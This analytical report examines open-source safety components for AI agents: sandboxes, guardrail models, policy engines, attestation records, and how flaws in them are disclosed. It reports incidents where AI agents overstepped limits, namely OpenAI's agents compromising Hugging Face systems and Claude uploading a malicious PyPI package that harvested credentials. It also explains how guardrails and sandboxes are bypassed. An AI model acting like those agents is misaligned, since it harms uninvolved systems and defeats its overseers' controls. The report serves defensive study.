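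Provenance does not show that code is good, because a careless or malicious maintainer can publish a flawed component with a valid signature. *Global Cyber Policy*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), describes such evidence as a means of transparency, not assurance. This evidence includes Sigstore's signatures, SLSA, a framework that grades how well a project documents and protects its builds, and in-toto, which produces signed statements about individual build steps.

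### TRACE and services that run elsewhere

A developer who installs a sandbox on her laptop can read the code and stay on one version. If the component runs on another company's servers, that company can change it at any time after she approves it, a risk Anthropic warns about with remote tools. Publishing the source code then does not help her much, because she cannot see which code the server is running.

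TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is a standard format for evidence about how an AI agent runs. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, developed it with the chip makers AMD and Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. Confidential computing uses processors that can run software in encrypted memory that even the machine's administrators cannot read. The processor computes a digest of the software it loads and signs the digest with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A TRACE record combines this signed evidence, called attestation, with details of the agent's model, rules and tool calls.

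PyPI's page includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. According to the page, anyone can verify each field without contacting the issuer. However, several fields contain only a digest, which is of little use without the original to compare it with.

| Part of the record | Contents in the sample | What an outsider needs to make use of it |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | AMD's protected environment and a digest of the software loaded | The expected digest, and trust in AMD |
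| Policy | Version 1.2.0, a digest of the rules, and the mode "enforce" | The rules themselves |
| Tool calls | A count of three and a digest of the transcript | The transcript |
| Build provenance | SLSA level 2, the build tool and a digest | The package and its source code |
| Model | A Claude model and a digest of its weights | The weights, which Anthropic does not publish |
| Appraisal | A positive verdict from a named verifier | The policy that the verifier applied |

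Suppose a bank's auditor receives a month of these records but not the bank's rules. She can tell from the unchanged digest that the same rules were loaded all month, but not whether they allowed an agent to pay a stranger a million dollars. Khare, writing about another tool, AgentTrace, similarly warns that a record of activity does not prove that an action was allowed.

OPAQUE bases its case for TRACE on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, during a security evaluation. The company argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force. OPAQUE is right, though it sells the kind of technology it is recommending. A TRACE record could have helped investigators determine which rules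 were loaded, but it would not have stopped the agents.

A measurement taken when a program starts doesn't by itself show what happens to the program an hour later. MITRE, a US research nonprofit, has worked with companies on a draft framework for continuous attestation and released it for public review.

OPAQUE presented TRACE in June 2026 as a developer preview that might change in incompatible ways before version 1.0. On 25 August, the Linux Foundation announced that it was taking over governance of the specification and named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements, so it is unclear who hosts that work.

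The foundation also reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the package from PyPI in ten weeks. Automated systems can download the same package many times, so this figure doesn't show how many companies issue TRACE records or how many people check them.

### Why a guardrail model is harder to audit

A sandbox applies its list of permitted addresses to every request in the same way. Nobody can read a guardrail model's weights as rules like these, so outsiders have to run the model on a text to find out how it handles it. Training data would help testers decide what to try, but OpenAI offered none in its announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard. If testers knew that the data contained no attacks in Polish, for instance, they would try Polish attacks first. The model's stated reasoning may help them understand a mistake, but it doesn't guarantee how the model will handle the next text.

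A guardrail that does well on one benchmark may not do well on another. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ShieldAgent, a guardrail model trained on 4,000 records of agent activity. Its F1 score was 0.83 on R-Judge and 0.18 on AgentHarm. R-Judge tests whether a guardrail can recognize unsafe actions in an agent's records, while AgentHarm tests whether it can spot malicious requests, so part of the drop may be because the second task was unfamiliar to the model. The researchers were also comparing ShieldAgent with their own system. Even so, an integrator who had seen only the R-Judge score would have greatly overestimated the model's performance on AgentHarm.

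### Guardrails with flaws of their own

The researchers' own system, EVOLVE, has a language model write guardrails as short Python programs. Each program takes the user's request and the agent's proposed action, and returns "True" if it detects a risk. EVOLVE keeps the programs in a library and merges new ones with similar older ones.

These guardrails are easier to inspect than model weights. One published example searches the agent's action for phrases such as "remove audit trail" and for attempts to copy files to a "public folder". Anyone reading the code can see exactly which phrases it covers.

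The study also checked whether the guardrails themselves were secure. The team chose ten types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of programming mistakes. These included missing authentication, sensitive data in log files, and command injection, in which text from outside ends up running as a command. The model was instructed to avoid all ten. In a separate step, a language model audited each program and repaired flawed ones in up to three rounds. EVOLVE discarded any that still failed.

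On average, more than 20% of the new programs that the models DeepSeek and GPT-4o wrote had a weakness. The worst group, GPT-4o's guardrails for internet-connected devices, reached 50%. Auditing and repair cut the rate from 44.78% to 8.20% for DeepSeek's programming guardrails and from 15.89% to 1.87% for GPT-4o's finance guardrails. In one case, a user wanted an agent to analyse genetic data and share the results with the family doctor. The first version of the guardrail could write sensitive information to a log file.

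Because a language model was judging repairs made by a language model, the team asked four outside security researchers to check a sample. For each of three benchmarks, the researchers inspected 120 programs from before the repairs and 120 from after, without seeing the automated auditor's verdicts. The table gives the number of programs judged vulnerable in each sample of 120.

| Benchmark | Before repair: auditor | Before repair: humans | After repair: auditor | After repair: humans |
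|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 33 | 32 | 11 | 10 |
| ASSEBench | 30 | 29 | 8 | 9 |
| AgentHarm | 26 | 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Total (of 360) | 89 | 86 | 25 | 26 |

By the human count, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 24% to 7%. The auditor's totals were similar, but its results for some individual programs differed. After the repairs, it passed 6 of the 26 programs that the humans considered vulnerable and flagged 5 that they considered safe.

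The humans looked for the same ten weaknesses as the auditor, so the counts leave out other kinds of flaws. The programs were also machine-written for particular test cases and had not been released as products, so their failure rates can't be used to estimate those of Anthropic's sandbox or AWS's policy engine. The results are a warning to teams that let a language model write their guardrails, because the model often introduced weaknesses it had been instructed to avoid.

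### Do many readers find flaws sooner?

Opening the code can bring flaws to light sooner, as supporters of open source often argue, but only if people with the skill, time and motivation read it. Heartbleed, a flaw in the open-source encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read data from the memory of web servers. It was in released versions for about two years before researchers found it in 2014, even though much of the web relied on the library.

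A new agent sandbox will usually have far fewer readers. Eight days after Hazmat's repository was created, Ecosyste.ms recorded three stars (users' bookmarks) and no forks. Stars and forks don't measure how many people read the code, and the project was too new to have attracted many readers. But anyone who installed Hazmat that week could not assume that strangers had already checked its code.

The established isolation tools that Anthropic found dependable in its products include gVisor and the Linux feature seccomp, which are open source, and the virtual-machine software from Apple and Microsoft that Cowork relies on, which is not. These results therefore do not clearly support the argument.

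Assigned reviewers may check code more thoroughly than casual readers do. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* describes how AWS reviews the engine that decides whether to allow requests to more than 200 of its services. Every change goes through automated tests, several rounds of code review, checks by a central security team and extensive attempts by outside specialists to break in. In 2019 AWS decided that these checks were not enough and sought further assurance.

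A professional audit of an open-source component can give users some of the same benefits if the report states which version the auditors examined and what they looked for. The report loses value as the code changes, and Anthropic updates its sandbox often. An integrator should ask who has examined the version she plans to install. If nobody has, she can at least hire someone to do it without the publisher's permission, because the code is open.

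### Should a defence be secret?

Publishing a defence also lets attackers search its code for mistakes and exploit one before the maintainers know about it. The standard reply comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. An army can replace a stolen key quickly, but it can't easily replace a whole system or keep it secret from everyone who might be captured.

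Kerckhoffs's principle suits a sandbox fairly well. An attacker who has read the code knows that the operating system blocks changes to files outside the project folder, but knowing this isn't enough to bypass the block. The secrets are passwords and keys, which are separate from the code and can be replaced by their owner. In Cowork, for example, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. The machine receives a token with limited powers for one session, and Anthropic's design allows that token to be revoked without affecting the user's credentials.

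The principle assumes that the code works. If it contains a flaw, publication helps whoever finds the flaw first. Keeping the source private would make the flaw harder to find but would not remove it, and attackers could still test the installed program.

A guardrail model's protection depends on attackers not knowing which texts it misjudges, and anyone with the weights can search for such texts on a private copy without the operator noticing. The model has no key or password that the operator could change to fix this. Someone has to retrain or replace the model, and products that use the old weights remain exposed until they update. A company that uses gpt-oss-safeguard can keep its written policy private, but this is a poor substitute for a key because users can infer much of the policy from what the model blocks.

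Publishing the weights still helps integrators, who can measure the model's errors on their own data before relying on it and run it without sending users' text to another company. Publishing is a good trade when the model is one layer among several, since a sandbox can still block an upload that the model fails to recognise, but a much worse one when the model is the only barrier to serious harm.

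## What happens when many products reuse one component?

A company that builds a published safety component into its product benefits from other people's work on it. It also gets the component's faults, and so does every other company that uses it.

### One policy engine, many frameworks

Many companies build their harness with an agent framework, a library of ready-made harness code such as LangChain, CrewAI or Google's Agent Development Kit. Each framework handles tool calls differently, so a policy engine written for one will not work in another without changes. Microsoft designed its Agent Governance Toolkit, released in April 2026, to connect to many frameworks through their extension points, the places where a framework lets outside code run. These are middleware in LangChain, hooks in CrewAI and plugins in Google's kit.

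Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* (2025), a draft specification, describes the adapter that links each framework to the engine. Suppose a company has built a customer-service agent with LangChain, and the model returns a call to a tool named `delete_user_record`. Before running the tool, LangChain passes the call to the adapter, which copies the tool's name and inputs into a request that has the same format for every framework. The engine checks whether the rules require human approval, whether the tool is on the permitted list, whether the inputs contain forbidden text and whether the agent has reached its call limit. If the call passes, LangChain runs the tool. Otherwise, the adapter returns a refusal with the reason. In an example that Microsoft published a week after the launch, two people must approve any action whose name starts with `delete_` within 30 minutes.

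If the engine hits an error while checking a call, it refuses the call. Each session also keeps a copy of the rules it started with, so nobody can change them mid-session. A company that tightened a rule in an emergency would have to restart any agents already running.

At launch, Microsoft listed six integrations of the toolkit as working. Dify offered the toolkit as a plugin in its marketplace, and LlamaIndex had its own integration. Adapters for LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK were on PyPI, and PydanticAI also had an adapter. Haystack's maintainers had merged the sixth integration into their own project, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*. A week later, Microsoft counted more than 20 adapters.

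Microsoft has since added the Agent Control Specification, which makes the rules reusable as well as the engine. The company argues that security teams otherwise have to rewrite the same policy for each framework's built-in controls. The specification defines eight points at which rules can apply, from the agent's startup to its shutdown, including before and after each tool call. In Microsoft's example, an email agent is not allowed to email outside addresses. The same rule files produce the same refusal in a Python program and a JavaScript one, so a mistake in those files would affect both programs.

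Microsoft produced the toolkit's speed and coverage figures itself. The advertised delay of under 0.1 milliseconds covers only comparing an action with the rules. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) reports that this step took 0.03 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases, on one Windows computer with no network. Adding trust checks and a tamper-evident log raised the figure to 0.42 milliseconds. Microsoft expects 5 to 50 milliseconds when agents on different machines exchange messages. Few users would notice the checks, since Microsoft estimates that a call to a language model takes 200 to 2,000 milliseconds.

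Microsoft also claims that the toolkit addresses all ten risks on a list for AI agents that OWASP, a software security nonprofit, published in December 2025. Microsoft itself paired each risk with a feature. It paired goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do, with a classifier that judges the intent behind an action. Yet Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* says that the toolkit does not detect hidden instructions that corrupt an agent's reasoning. "Addresses" here means that the toolkit has a feature aimed at the risk, not necessarily that the feature stops it. The developers of SingGuard-NSFA compared their guardrail models with the same list and claimed to cover only six of the ten risks.

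### Adding heads to an existing guardrail model

Companies can also reuse a guardrail model by keeping the trained model and adding small parts to it. The SingGuard team (2026) at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, tested this in July 2026.

A guardrail model turns each text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. A classification head is a small network that takes the embedding and returns a score for one kind of risk, such as prompt injection. To train a head, developers run labelled texts through the model and adjust only the head's parameters, so the model's existing abilities don't change. The model processes each text only once, however many heads use the embedding. On the smallest SingGuard model, going from 5 heads to 50,000 raised the time per text from 45 to 54 milliseconds.

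The team added heads to Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained mainly to recognise harmful content such as hate speech, not attacks on agents. On Ant Group's benchmark of 63,431 user requests in 133 languages, the model's F1 score rose from 67.66% to 85.23%.

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are threats, and recall is the share of threats that the model flags. The formula is:

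F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Llama Guard 3 on its own had 95.10% precision but 52.51% recall, so it was usually right when it flagged something but missed nearly half of the threats. With the new heads, recall rose to 94.10%, and the F1 of 85.23% implies that precision fell to about 78%.

The benchmark contains 29,474 threats and 33,957 harmless requests. The heads therefore cut the number of missed threats from about 14,000 to about 1,700, but raised the number of false alarms from about 800 to about 7,900, nearly a quarter of the harmless requests. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the benchmark's harmless requests deliberately resemble attacks. An operator can also require a higher score before blocking anything, but would then miss more threats. A company that looked only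 at the 17.6 points could underestimate how many customers it would turn away.

Ant Group measured the gain on a benchmark it had built by much the same process as the training data, and it acknowledges that building both may have inflated its results. On a second test, which it adapted from five public datasets, F1 rose by only 3.0 points. The smaller gain is the better guide for a company with different data, though Ant Group also used its process to assign the labels in that test.

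All the heads rely on the same frozen model. If an attacker finds wording that the model represents badly, several heads may miss it at once, and every other product that uses the model may miss it too.

### Conditions the integrator must meet

The SingGuard models examine one text at a time, so an integrator needs another way to catch an attack spread over several messages. Engineers call this kind of requirement an assumption of use, meaning a condition that the surrounding product must meet for the component to be safe.

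The car industry has a developed version of this idea. Component makers found ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, hard to apply because they often did not know how a part would be used in the finished vehicle or what it would have to work with, as Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context* recounts. The standard addressed this problem with the "safety element out of context", a component that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. ISO (2012) gave the concept its own clause in part 10.

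Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that the supplier writes down justified assumptions in place of the missing information and derives the component's safety requirements from them. For example, a software supplier may assume that other parts of the car protect messages from corruption in transit, a typical assumption listed by the chip maker Renesas. The supplier then passes the assumptions to the integrator. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the safety documentation of another chip maker, Microchip, requires the integrator to verify and fulfil every one.

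If an assumption doesn't match the real vehicle, the integrator works out the consequences. According to the engineering company Embitel, the integrator can accept the difference if the vehicle still meets its safety goals, change the vehicle's design, or have the component changed. The engineering paper *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) discusses the difficulties of dividing the work between carmakers, their suppliers and chip makers.

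Microsoft's documentation for its toolkit contains material for such a list. The engine allows everything if no rules are loaded, so a developer could add the toolkit, forget the rule files and see "governed" on the dashboard while the engine enforced nothing. An empty list of permitted tools also permits all tools, and Microsoft warns that a typing mistake in a rule file can silently switch off every prohibition. The company tells integrators to review and adapt its sample rules before using them in a real product, recommends a strict mode that refuses anything no rule permits, and says the toolkit needs operating-system isolation beneath it.

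These warnings are useful, but each developer has to collect them from several pages and turn them into checks. With a list in the style of ISO 26262, integrators would not each have to repeat that work. The table shows an example for an agent sandbox, based partly on weaknesses that Anthropic and GitLab have reported in their own products.

| Assumption of use | How the integrator can check it | What happens if it is false |
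|---|---|---|
| The harness runs every command inside the sandbox | Trace every route by which the agent can start a command | A command runs with the user's full permissions |
| The product stops if the sandbox is missing | Remove the sandbox and start the agent | The agent works without protection |
| Everything a permitted address can do is acceptable | List the service's functions, including uploads to other accounts | The agent sends private files through an approved address |
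| The settings block folders that hold secrets | Try to read a dummy key from inside the sandbox | The agent can read passwords and keys |
| The agent cannot change the sandbox's settings | Try to edit them from inside the sandbox | The agent can loosen its own limits |
| The operating system has current security updates | Compare its version with the supplier's latest | A known flaw may let a command escape |

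The publisher would have to revise the list whenever a new version changed a default, and integrators would have to repeat the affected checks. Even with a better list, the maintainers of an open-source sandbox may never learn that an integrator has skipped it, because anyone can download the sandbox without telling them. In the car industry, by contrast, a chip maker usually sells to companies it knows and can answer their questions about an assumption.

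### Ten products and one fault

Suppose ten companies each make a product that needs a sandbox, and any sandbox has a 1% chance of containing a certain serious fault. The companies could all use one shared sandbox, or each could write its own. In this simplified example, every product that uses a faulty sandbox fails, and faults in separately written sandboxes are independent.

If ten products use separate sandboxes, each with a 1% chance of failing, the expected number of failures is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The expected number is also 0.1 if they share one sandbox, because there is a 1% chance of ten failures, but those failures always happen together.

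| | One shared sandbox | Ten independent sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failed products | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one product fails | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that two or more fail | 1% | 0.4% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1% | 1 in 100 billion billion |

A company that cares only about its own product has no reason to prefer either arrangement, since its risk is 1% in both. But if the ten products were the booking systems of ten hospitals in one city, the city would have reason to worry about the shared sandbox, because if it failed, patients could not turn to another hospital. Sharing also helps attackers, who would need to find only one fault to attack all ten.

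The calculation changes once people look for the fault and repair it. Suppose that each company's engineers have a 20% chance of finding the fault, if it exists, before an attacker does. With separate sandboxes, each team can find only the fault in its own, and the expected number of failures falls from 0.1 to 0.08. With a shared sandbox, a fault found by one team can be repaired for all ten products. The chance that all ten teams miss it is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the expected number of failures falls to about 0.011. The chance that all ten products fail together drops from 1% to about 0.1%, which is still far higher than with separate sandboxes.

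This benefit depends on the companies checking for faults. If nine of them leave the checking to the tenth, the chance of finding the fault falls back to 20% and the expected number of failures is 0.08, the same as with separate sandboxes but with nine fewer sets of checks. The calculation also assumes that all ten install the repair in time. Teams that pin an exact version, as Rubinlake advises for Microsoft's toolkit, have to install the repair deliberately.

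The other assumptions are also too simple. Ten separately written sandboxes would rarely fail independently, because many would rely on the same operating-system features and their programmers could make the same mistakes. A shared sandbox might have less than a 1% chance of the fault if specialists wrote it and many others had tested it. At Anthropic, established isolation tools held and the company's own additions failed, which suggests that this advantage can be large. A fault in shared code may also affect only the products that use a certain feature or setting.

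A single company is therefore usually better off sharing a component, since it could seldom write a sandbox as good as an established one. The danger of a common failure falls mainly on people who depend on many of the products at once. Integrators can reduce this danger by combining components from different projects, such as a sandbox from one and a policy engine from another. If each had a 1% chance of letting a certain upload through, and their failures were independent, both would let it through only once in 10,000 cases. They would not give that protection if they relied on the same faulty library.

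### What download and star counts show

Estimating how far a shared fault could spread requires knowing how many products run the component, in which versions and with what settings. The public figures are download counts and stars, which don't measure any of these.

The SingGuard paper lists Hugging Face download counts, as of July 2026, for the ten guardrail models it tested against its own. The most downloaded, a small prompt-injection detector called DeBERTa-PI-v2, had 5.54 million downloads and an F1 score of 52.93% on the benchmark of user requests. AgentDoG1.5-FG, a model built for agent security, had 59 downloads and the highest score of the ten, 84.76%.

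The comparison shows that an integrator can't use downloads as a measure of quality, particularly for a task the model's developers did not have in mind. It doesn't show that the popular model is bad, because its developers made it for prompt injection in English, while the benchmark covers other threats and 132 other languages. The popular model had also had two years to accumulate downloads, while AgentDoG1.5-FG had been out for about a month. AgentDoG1.5-FG did much worse at judging agents' responses, scoring 56.27%.

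Downloads are also an uncertain measure of use. Automated systems can inflate them, as with the TRACE package, while a company that keeps one internal copy for all its products may account for a single download. A download also does not show that the component is doing anything, since a copy of Microsoft's toolkit counts the same whether or not it has any rules loaded.

Stars are even weaker evidence of use, because a GitHub user can bookmark a project without installing it. Gitpedia's *Agent governance toolkit*, a page on a site that collects information about software projects, lists 4,328 stars and 607 forks for Microsoft's toolkit. These numbers show that the project attracted attention, but not how many products a fault in the policy engine would expose.

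Dependency lists name the projects that need a component and often the version, but public lists leave out most private software. A company can still keep a complete list for its own products, including components bundled in a framework, so that it knows which products share a fault.

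## Who is told when a safety component fails or is tampered with?

Even a company that lists every component in its products can't act on a fault until it hears about it. Maintainers, researchers and software suppliers have an established way of sharing news of faults. It works better for people who install a component themselves than for people who receive it inside another product, as Claude Code's users receive Anthropic's sandbox.

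### The usual path of a flaw

Suppose a researcher finds that an open-source sandbox lets agents reach forbidden addresses, and that a company has built this sandbox into a coding agent it sells. The news normally travels as follows:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the sandbox's maintainers, so that attackers do not learn of it first.
2. The maintainers confirm the flaw and write a repair.
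3. They publish a new version that contains the repair.
4. An authorised organisation gives the flaw a CVE number.
5. The maintainers publish an advisory, a notice that states which versions have the flaw, which version repairs it and how serious it is. Scanning tools copy the details and warn anyone who has an affected version.
6. The company puts the new version into its coding agent, releases an update and tells its customers.

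The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, coordinates some of these cases. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* aims for CISA, the supplier and the finder to disclose the vulnerability at the same time, so that users get clear instructions promptly.

CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and many of them are suppliers that number flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the authority closest to the product, often its supplier, the first chance to assign a number. If a flaw is already public and that authority declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the flaw qualifies and, if so, has another authority assign the number. The rules recommend, but do not require, disclosing a flaw and giving it a number whenever people other than the supplier need to act.

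Many flaws reported to maintainers have not been repaired. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in other people's software. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had acknowledged 3,635 and repaired 629, about 12% of those reported. Some reports were recent and some may be false alarms, so the other 88% are not all neglected flaws. But users don't hear about a real flaw until somebody deals with the report.

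When a safety component is built into another product, warnings about it tend not to reach the product's customers. An advisory about a sandbox inside a coding agent names the sandbox, but the customer knows only the name of the agent. Her scanning tool may not recognise the sandbox if the agent's vendor has packed it into a larger program. The sandbox's maintainers often cannot warn her directly because they do not know which companies use their code. She depends on the vendor to notice the advisory and pass it on.

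Failures of guardrail models mostly fall outside this system. The CVE rules advise against treating a detector bypass as a vulnerability unless the product explicitly claims to detect that pattern. If a guardrail model misses one wording of a prompt injection, its publisher may retrain it without a CVE, and scanners then won't flag products that still use the old weights. The rules do recommend treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. This could cover a policy engine that allows everything when no rules are loaded, as Microsoft's does, although Microsoft documents this behaviour as a limitation.

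### Two flaws in Anthropic's sandbox

Anthropic publishes the sandbox-runtime library and builds it into Claude Code, so it knew that Claude Code used the library. Two flaws in the library each let traffic past a network limit, yet many Claude Code users received no direct warning, according to the researcher who reported the second flaw.

An outside developer reported the first flaw, and Anthropic released a fix on 26 November 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a copy of the advisory in a database for scanning tools, followed on 4 December. It lists every version of sandbox-runtime before 0.0.16 as affected but does not mention Claude Code, which received no CVE of its own.

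SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes the objections of Aonan Guan, the researcher who reported the second flaw. He says Claude Code's users received no warning of the first flaw, and that a team with the affected settings "had no way to know the sandbox was effectively off", at the time or afterwards. He adds that most users do not know the library exists.

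Even a team that tracked the library could have missed the notice, because the advisory rates the flaw at 2.3 out of 10 and many teams set their scanners to report only serious flaws. The rating assumes an attacker who already has high privileges on the user's machine. That assumption suits an ordinary program better than an agent's sandbox, because a prompt injection can let an outsider direct an agent that already has its user's permissions.

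Guan reported the second flaw on 3 April 2026 through Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Anthropic marked his report as a duplicate. He complains that the company neither assigned a CVE nor mentioned the flaw in its release notes. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own security team had already found and fixed the flaw. The fix appeared in the library's public repository on 27 March and reached users in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March.

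If those dates are right, Anthropic fixed the flaw before Guan reported it. That settles who found it first, but doesn't address his complaint that users were never told. A supplier can have a good reason to delay a notice, since it also informs attackers and many users need a few days to update. That reason is weaker here because the fix was already public. An attacker who followed the repository could have worked out what had changed, but a typical Claude Code user would never have looked there.

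The two sides also disagree about which version is safe. Guan says the flaw remained until version 2.1.90, released in April, while Anthropic says 2.1.88 fixed it. Anyone can read the fix in the library, but Claude Code itself is not open source, so an outsider would have to test the versions to settle this. An advisory would have given users a definite answer. Without one, the cautious choice was 2.1.90 or later.

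Some users learned of the second flaw indirectly. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, published *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) on 21 May, citing SecurityWeek. The team told people to update at once and to limit the sensitive data their agents could reach.

No public evidence shows that anyone exploited the flaws. The OECD's *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records no confirmed case. This is only mildly reassuring, because users who did not know the limit had failed had no reason to search their records for leaks.

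### The length of the exposure

Both flaws were present from 20 October 2025, when the sandbox became generally available. The first lasted 37 days, until 26 November. By Anthropic's account, the second lasted until 31 March 2026, a total of 162 days.

| | First flaw | Second flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Start of exposure | 20 October 2025 | 20 October 2025 |
| Repaired version available | 26 November 2025 | 31 March 2026 |
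| Days between them | 37 | 162 |
| Public notice | 4 December 2025, for the library only | By 20 May 2026, from people outside Anthropic |
| Days from repair to notice | 8 | Up to 50 |

The two periods overlap, so at least one of the flaws was present for 162 days in total, not 199. If Guan is right about the version, the second period was slightly longer. Each user's exposure depended on when she installed and updated Claude Code. Someone who installed it in February 2026 never had the first flaw, and had the second for at most two months if she updated on 31 March. Someone who did not update stayed exposed after that date.

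Four days passed between the public fix for the second flaw and the Claude Code update. During that time, attackers could see from the repository what to look for, but Claude Code's users could not yet install the fix. The gap would probably be longer for an unrelated company, which would first have to notice the change and then test it in its own product. A maintainer who knows the main integrators can warn them privately so that everyone releases the fix on the same day.

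A notice is still useful after an update fixes a vulnerability, even if the update installs automatically, because users' keys may already have leaked. Users need the dates and the affected settings to decide whether to check their network records and replace their passwords.

### Later advisories and changes of policy

Claude Code has since received CVEs of its own for other sandbox flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), published on 21 April, describes one that could let an agent write files outside the project folder. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-39861* gives its severity as 10.0, the maximum. Users with automatic updates had already received the fix, and others should install version 2.1.64 or later, according to the notice. That version number is lower than 2.1.88, so the fix presumably came out before 31 March, at least three weeks before the advisory. Anthropic's users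 got a delayed notice of this flaw, which fits the argument for letting people update first, but the company gave them no notice of the second network flaw.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) followed on 24 July and covered another sandbox escape. In November, the blogger rulestack (2026) described a further escape, CVE-2026-88968, which affected Claude Code on Macs.

The location of the faulty code may explain part of the difference. The flaws with Claude Code numbers involve the product's own handling of files, whereas the two network flaws were in the shared library. But this doesn't explain why the second network flaw had no number. In July 2026, GitLab's list for sandbox-runtime still had only one advisory, *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, which concerns the first flaw.

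In May 2026, Anthropic closed its separate disclosure programme to new submissions and sent researchers to the bug bounty programme instead. Callahan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that on 28 July Anthropic also became a CVE Numbering Authority for the software it develops, maintains or distributes, including its open-source projects. The article quotes nobody from Anthropic or the CVE Program.

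If the report is correct, Anthropic can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own software without waiting for anyone else, and it decides first whether a flaw in its sandbox deserves one. Under the CVE rules, the supervising body can overrule a refusal once the flaw is public, but an outsider has to know about the flaw and ask for a number.

### When someone tampers with a component

Flaws are usually mistakes, but in a supply-chain compromise someone deliberately puts harmful code into software that others will install, for example by taking over a maintainer's account. Safety components are attractive targets because they need wide access to work. A sandbox's supervisor runs outside the restrictions it places on the agent, and a proxy like Nono's handles the real keys, which are withheld from the agent. Someone who controlled such a component could copy the keys and loosen the restrictions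 while the product still reported that the agent was confined.

The best-known attempt of this kind involved xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on the project for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, contained a backdoor that could have let its creator run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to xz. He published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the release.

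Freund could not start by telling the maintainers, as is usual, because one of them appeared to be responsible. He told the security team of Debian, a Linux distribution, and then a private mailing list shared by several distributions. The distributions withdrew the affected versions and went back to older ones, and the backdoor received a CVE with the highest severity score. It had reached the test editions of Debian, Fedora and others, but not the stable editions that most servers use. Nobody has publicly confirmed who was behind the maintainer's name.

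Harmful code can spread quickly through a public package store, as an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 shows, although nobody altered an existing tool. During a security test, Claude registered an account on PyPI and uploaded a malicious package (Willison, 2026). According to Anthropic, Claude wrongly assumed that every system it could reach was part of the exercise. Automated scanners had the package removed after about an hour, but it had already run on 15 real systems.

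One of those systems belonged to a security company that routinely installs new Python packages to check them for malware. The package ran there and sent credentials back to Claude, because the company's scanner kept them where the software it was checking could reach them. An integrator who adds a scanner or guardrail to a product should ask what that tool could expose if the material it inspects, or the tool itself, turned out to be hostile.

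The CVE catalogue is an unreliable source of warnings about malicious packages. Its rules allow a CVE number for a legitimate product that somebody has made malicious, as with xz, but forbid one for general-purpose malicious code. A package that was harmful from the start would not normally qualify, so a scanner that relies only on CVEs would not flag it. The package store can delete the file, but it cannot remove copies from users' machines or, where downloads are anonymous, notify the people who have them.

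Tampering requires more than an update, because the harmful code may have copied keys or installed other programs before anyone removed it. A useful notice gives the exact versions affected and the hours they were available. It tells anyone who installed one to replace every credential the component could reach and rebuild the machine from a clean copy.

### One CVE for several products

Under the CVE rules, products that are vulnerable because they share the same code are supposed to share one CVE number, so that a flaw in a popular library does not produce hundreds of entries. This rules out giving each of those products its own CVE, the remedy that Guan's complaint about the first flaw suggests. Suppliers do not always follow the rule. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security centre, lists a separate CVE that the software company SAP assigned to one of its products for including an outdated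 version of OpenSSL.

When a supplier updates a faulty library in its product, the rules recommend that its notice to customers cite the library's CVE. Anthropic could therefore have published a Claude Code advisory that cited CVE-2025-66479. Users would have recognised the product's name, and the flaw would not have needed a second CVE number.

Some suppliers can now also add this information to the catalogue. The CVE Board planned a pilot in which three to five suppliers would add statements to existing records, explaining how an upstream flaw affected their products. According to the CVE Program, these statements have appeared in the official list since 1 April 2026. A scanner that reads them could warn a customer who knows only the product's name. The pilot is open only to suppliers that are numbering authorities, which excludes many small companies that build agents. It also cannot help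 with a flaw that has no CVE, like the second one in sandbox-runtime.

### Inventories and signatures

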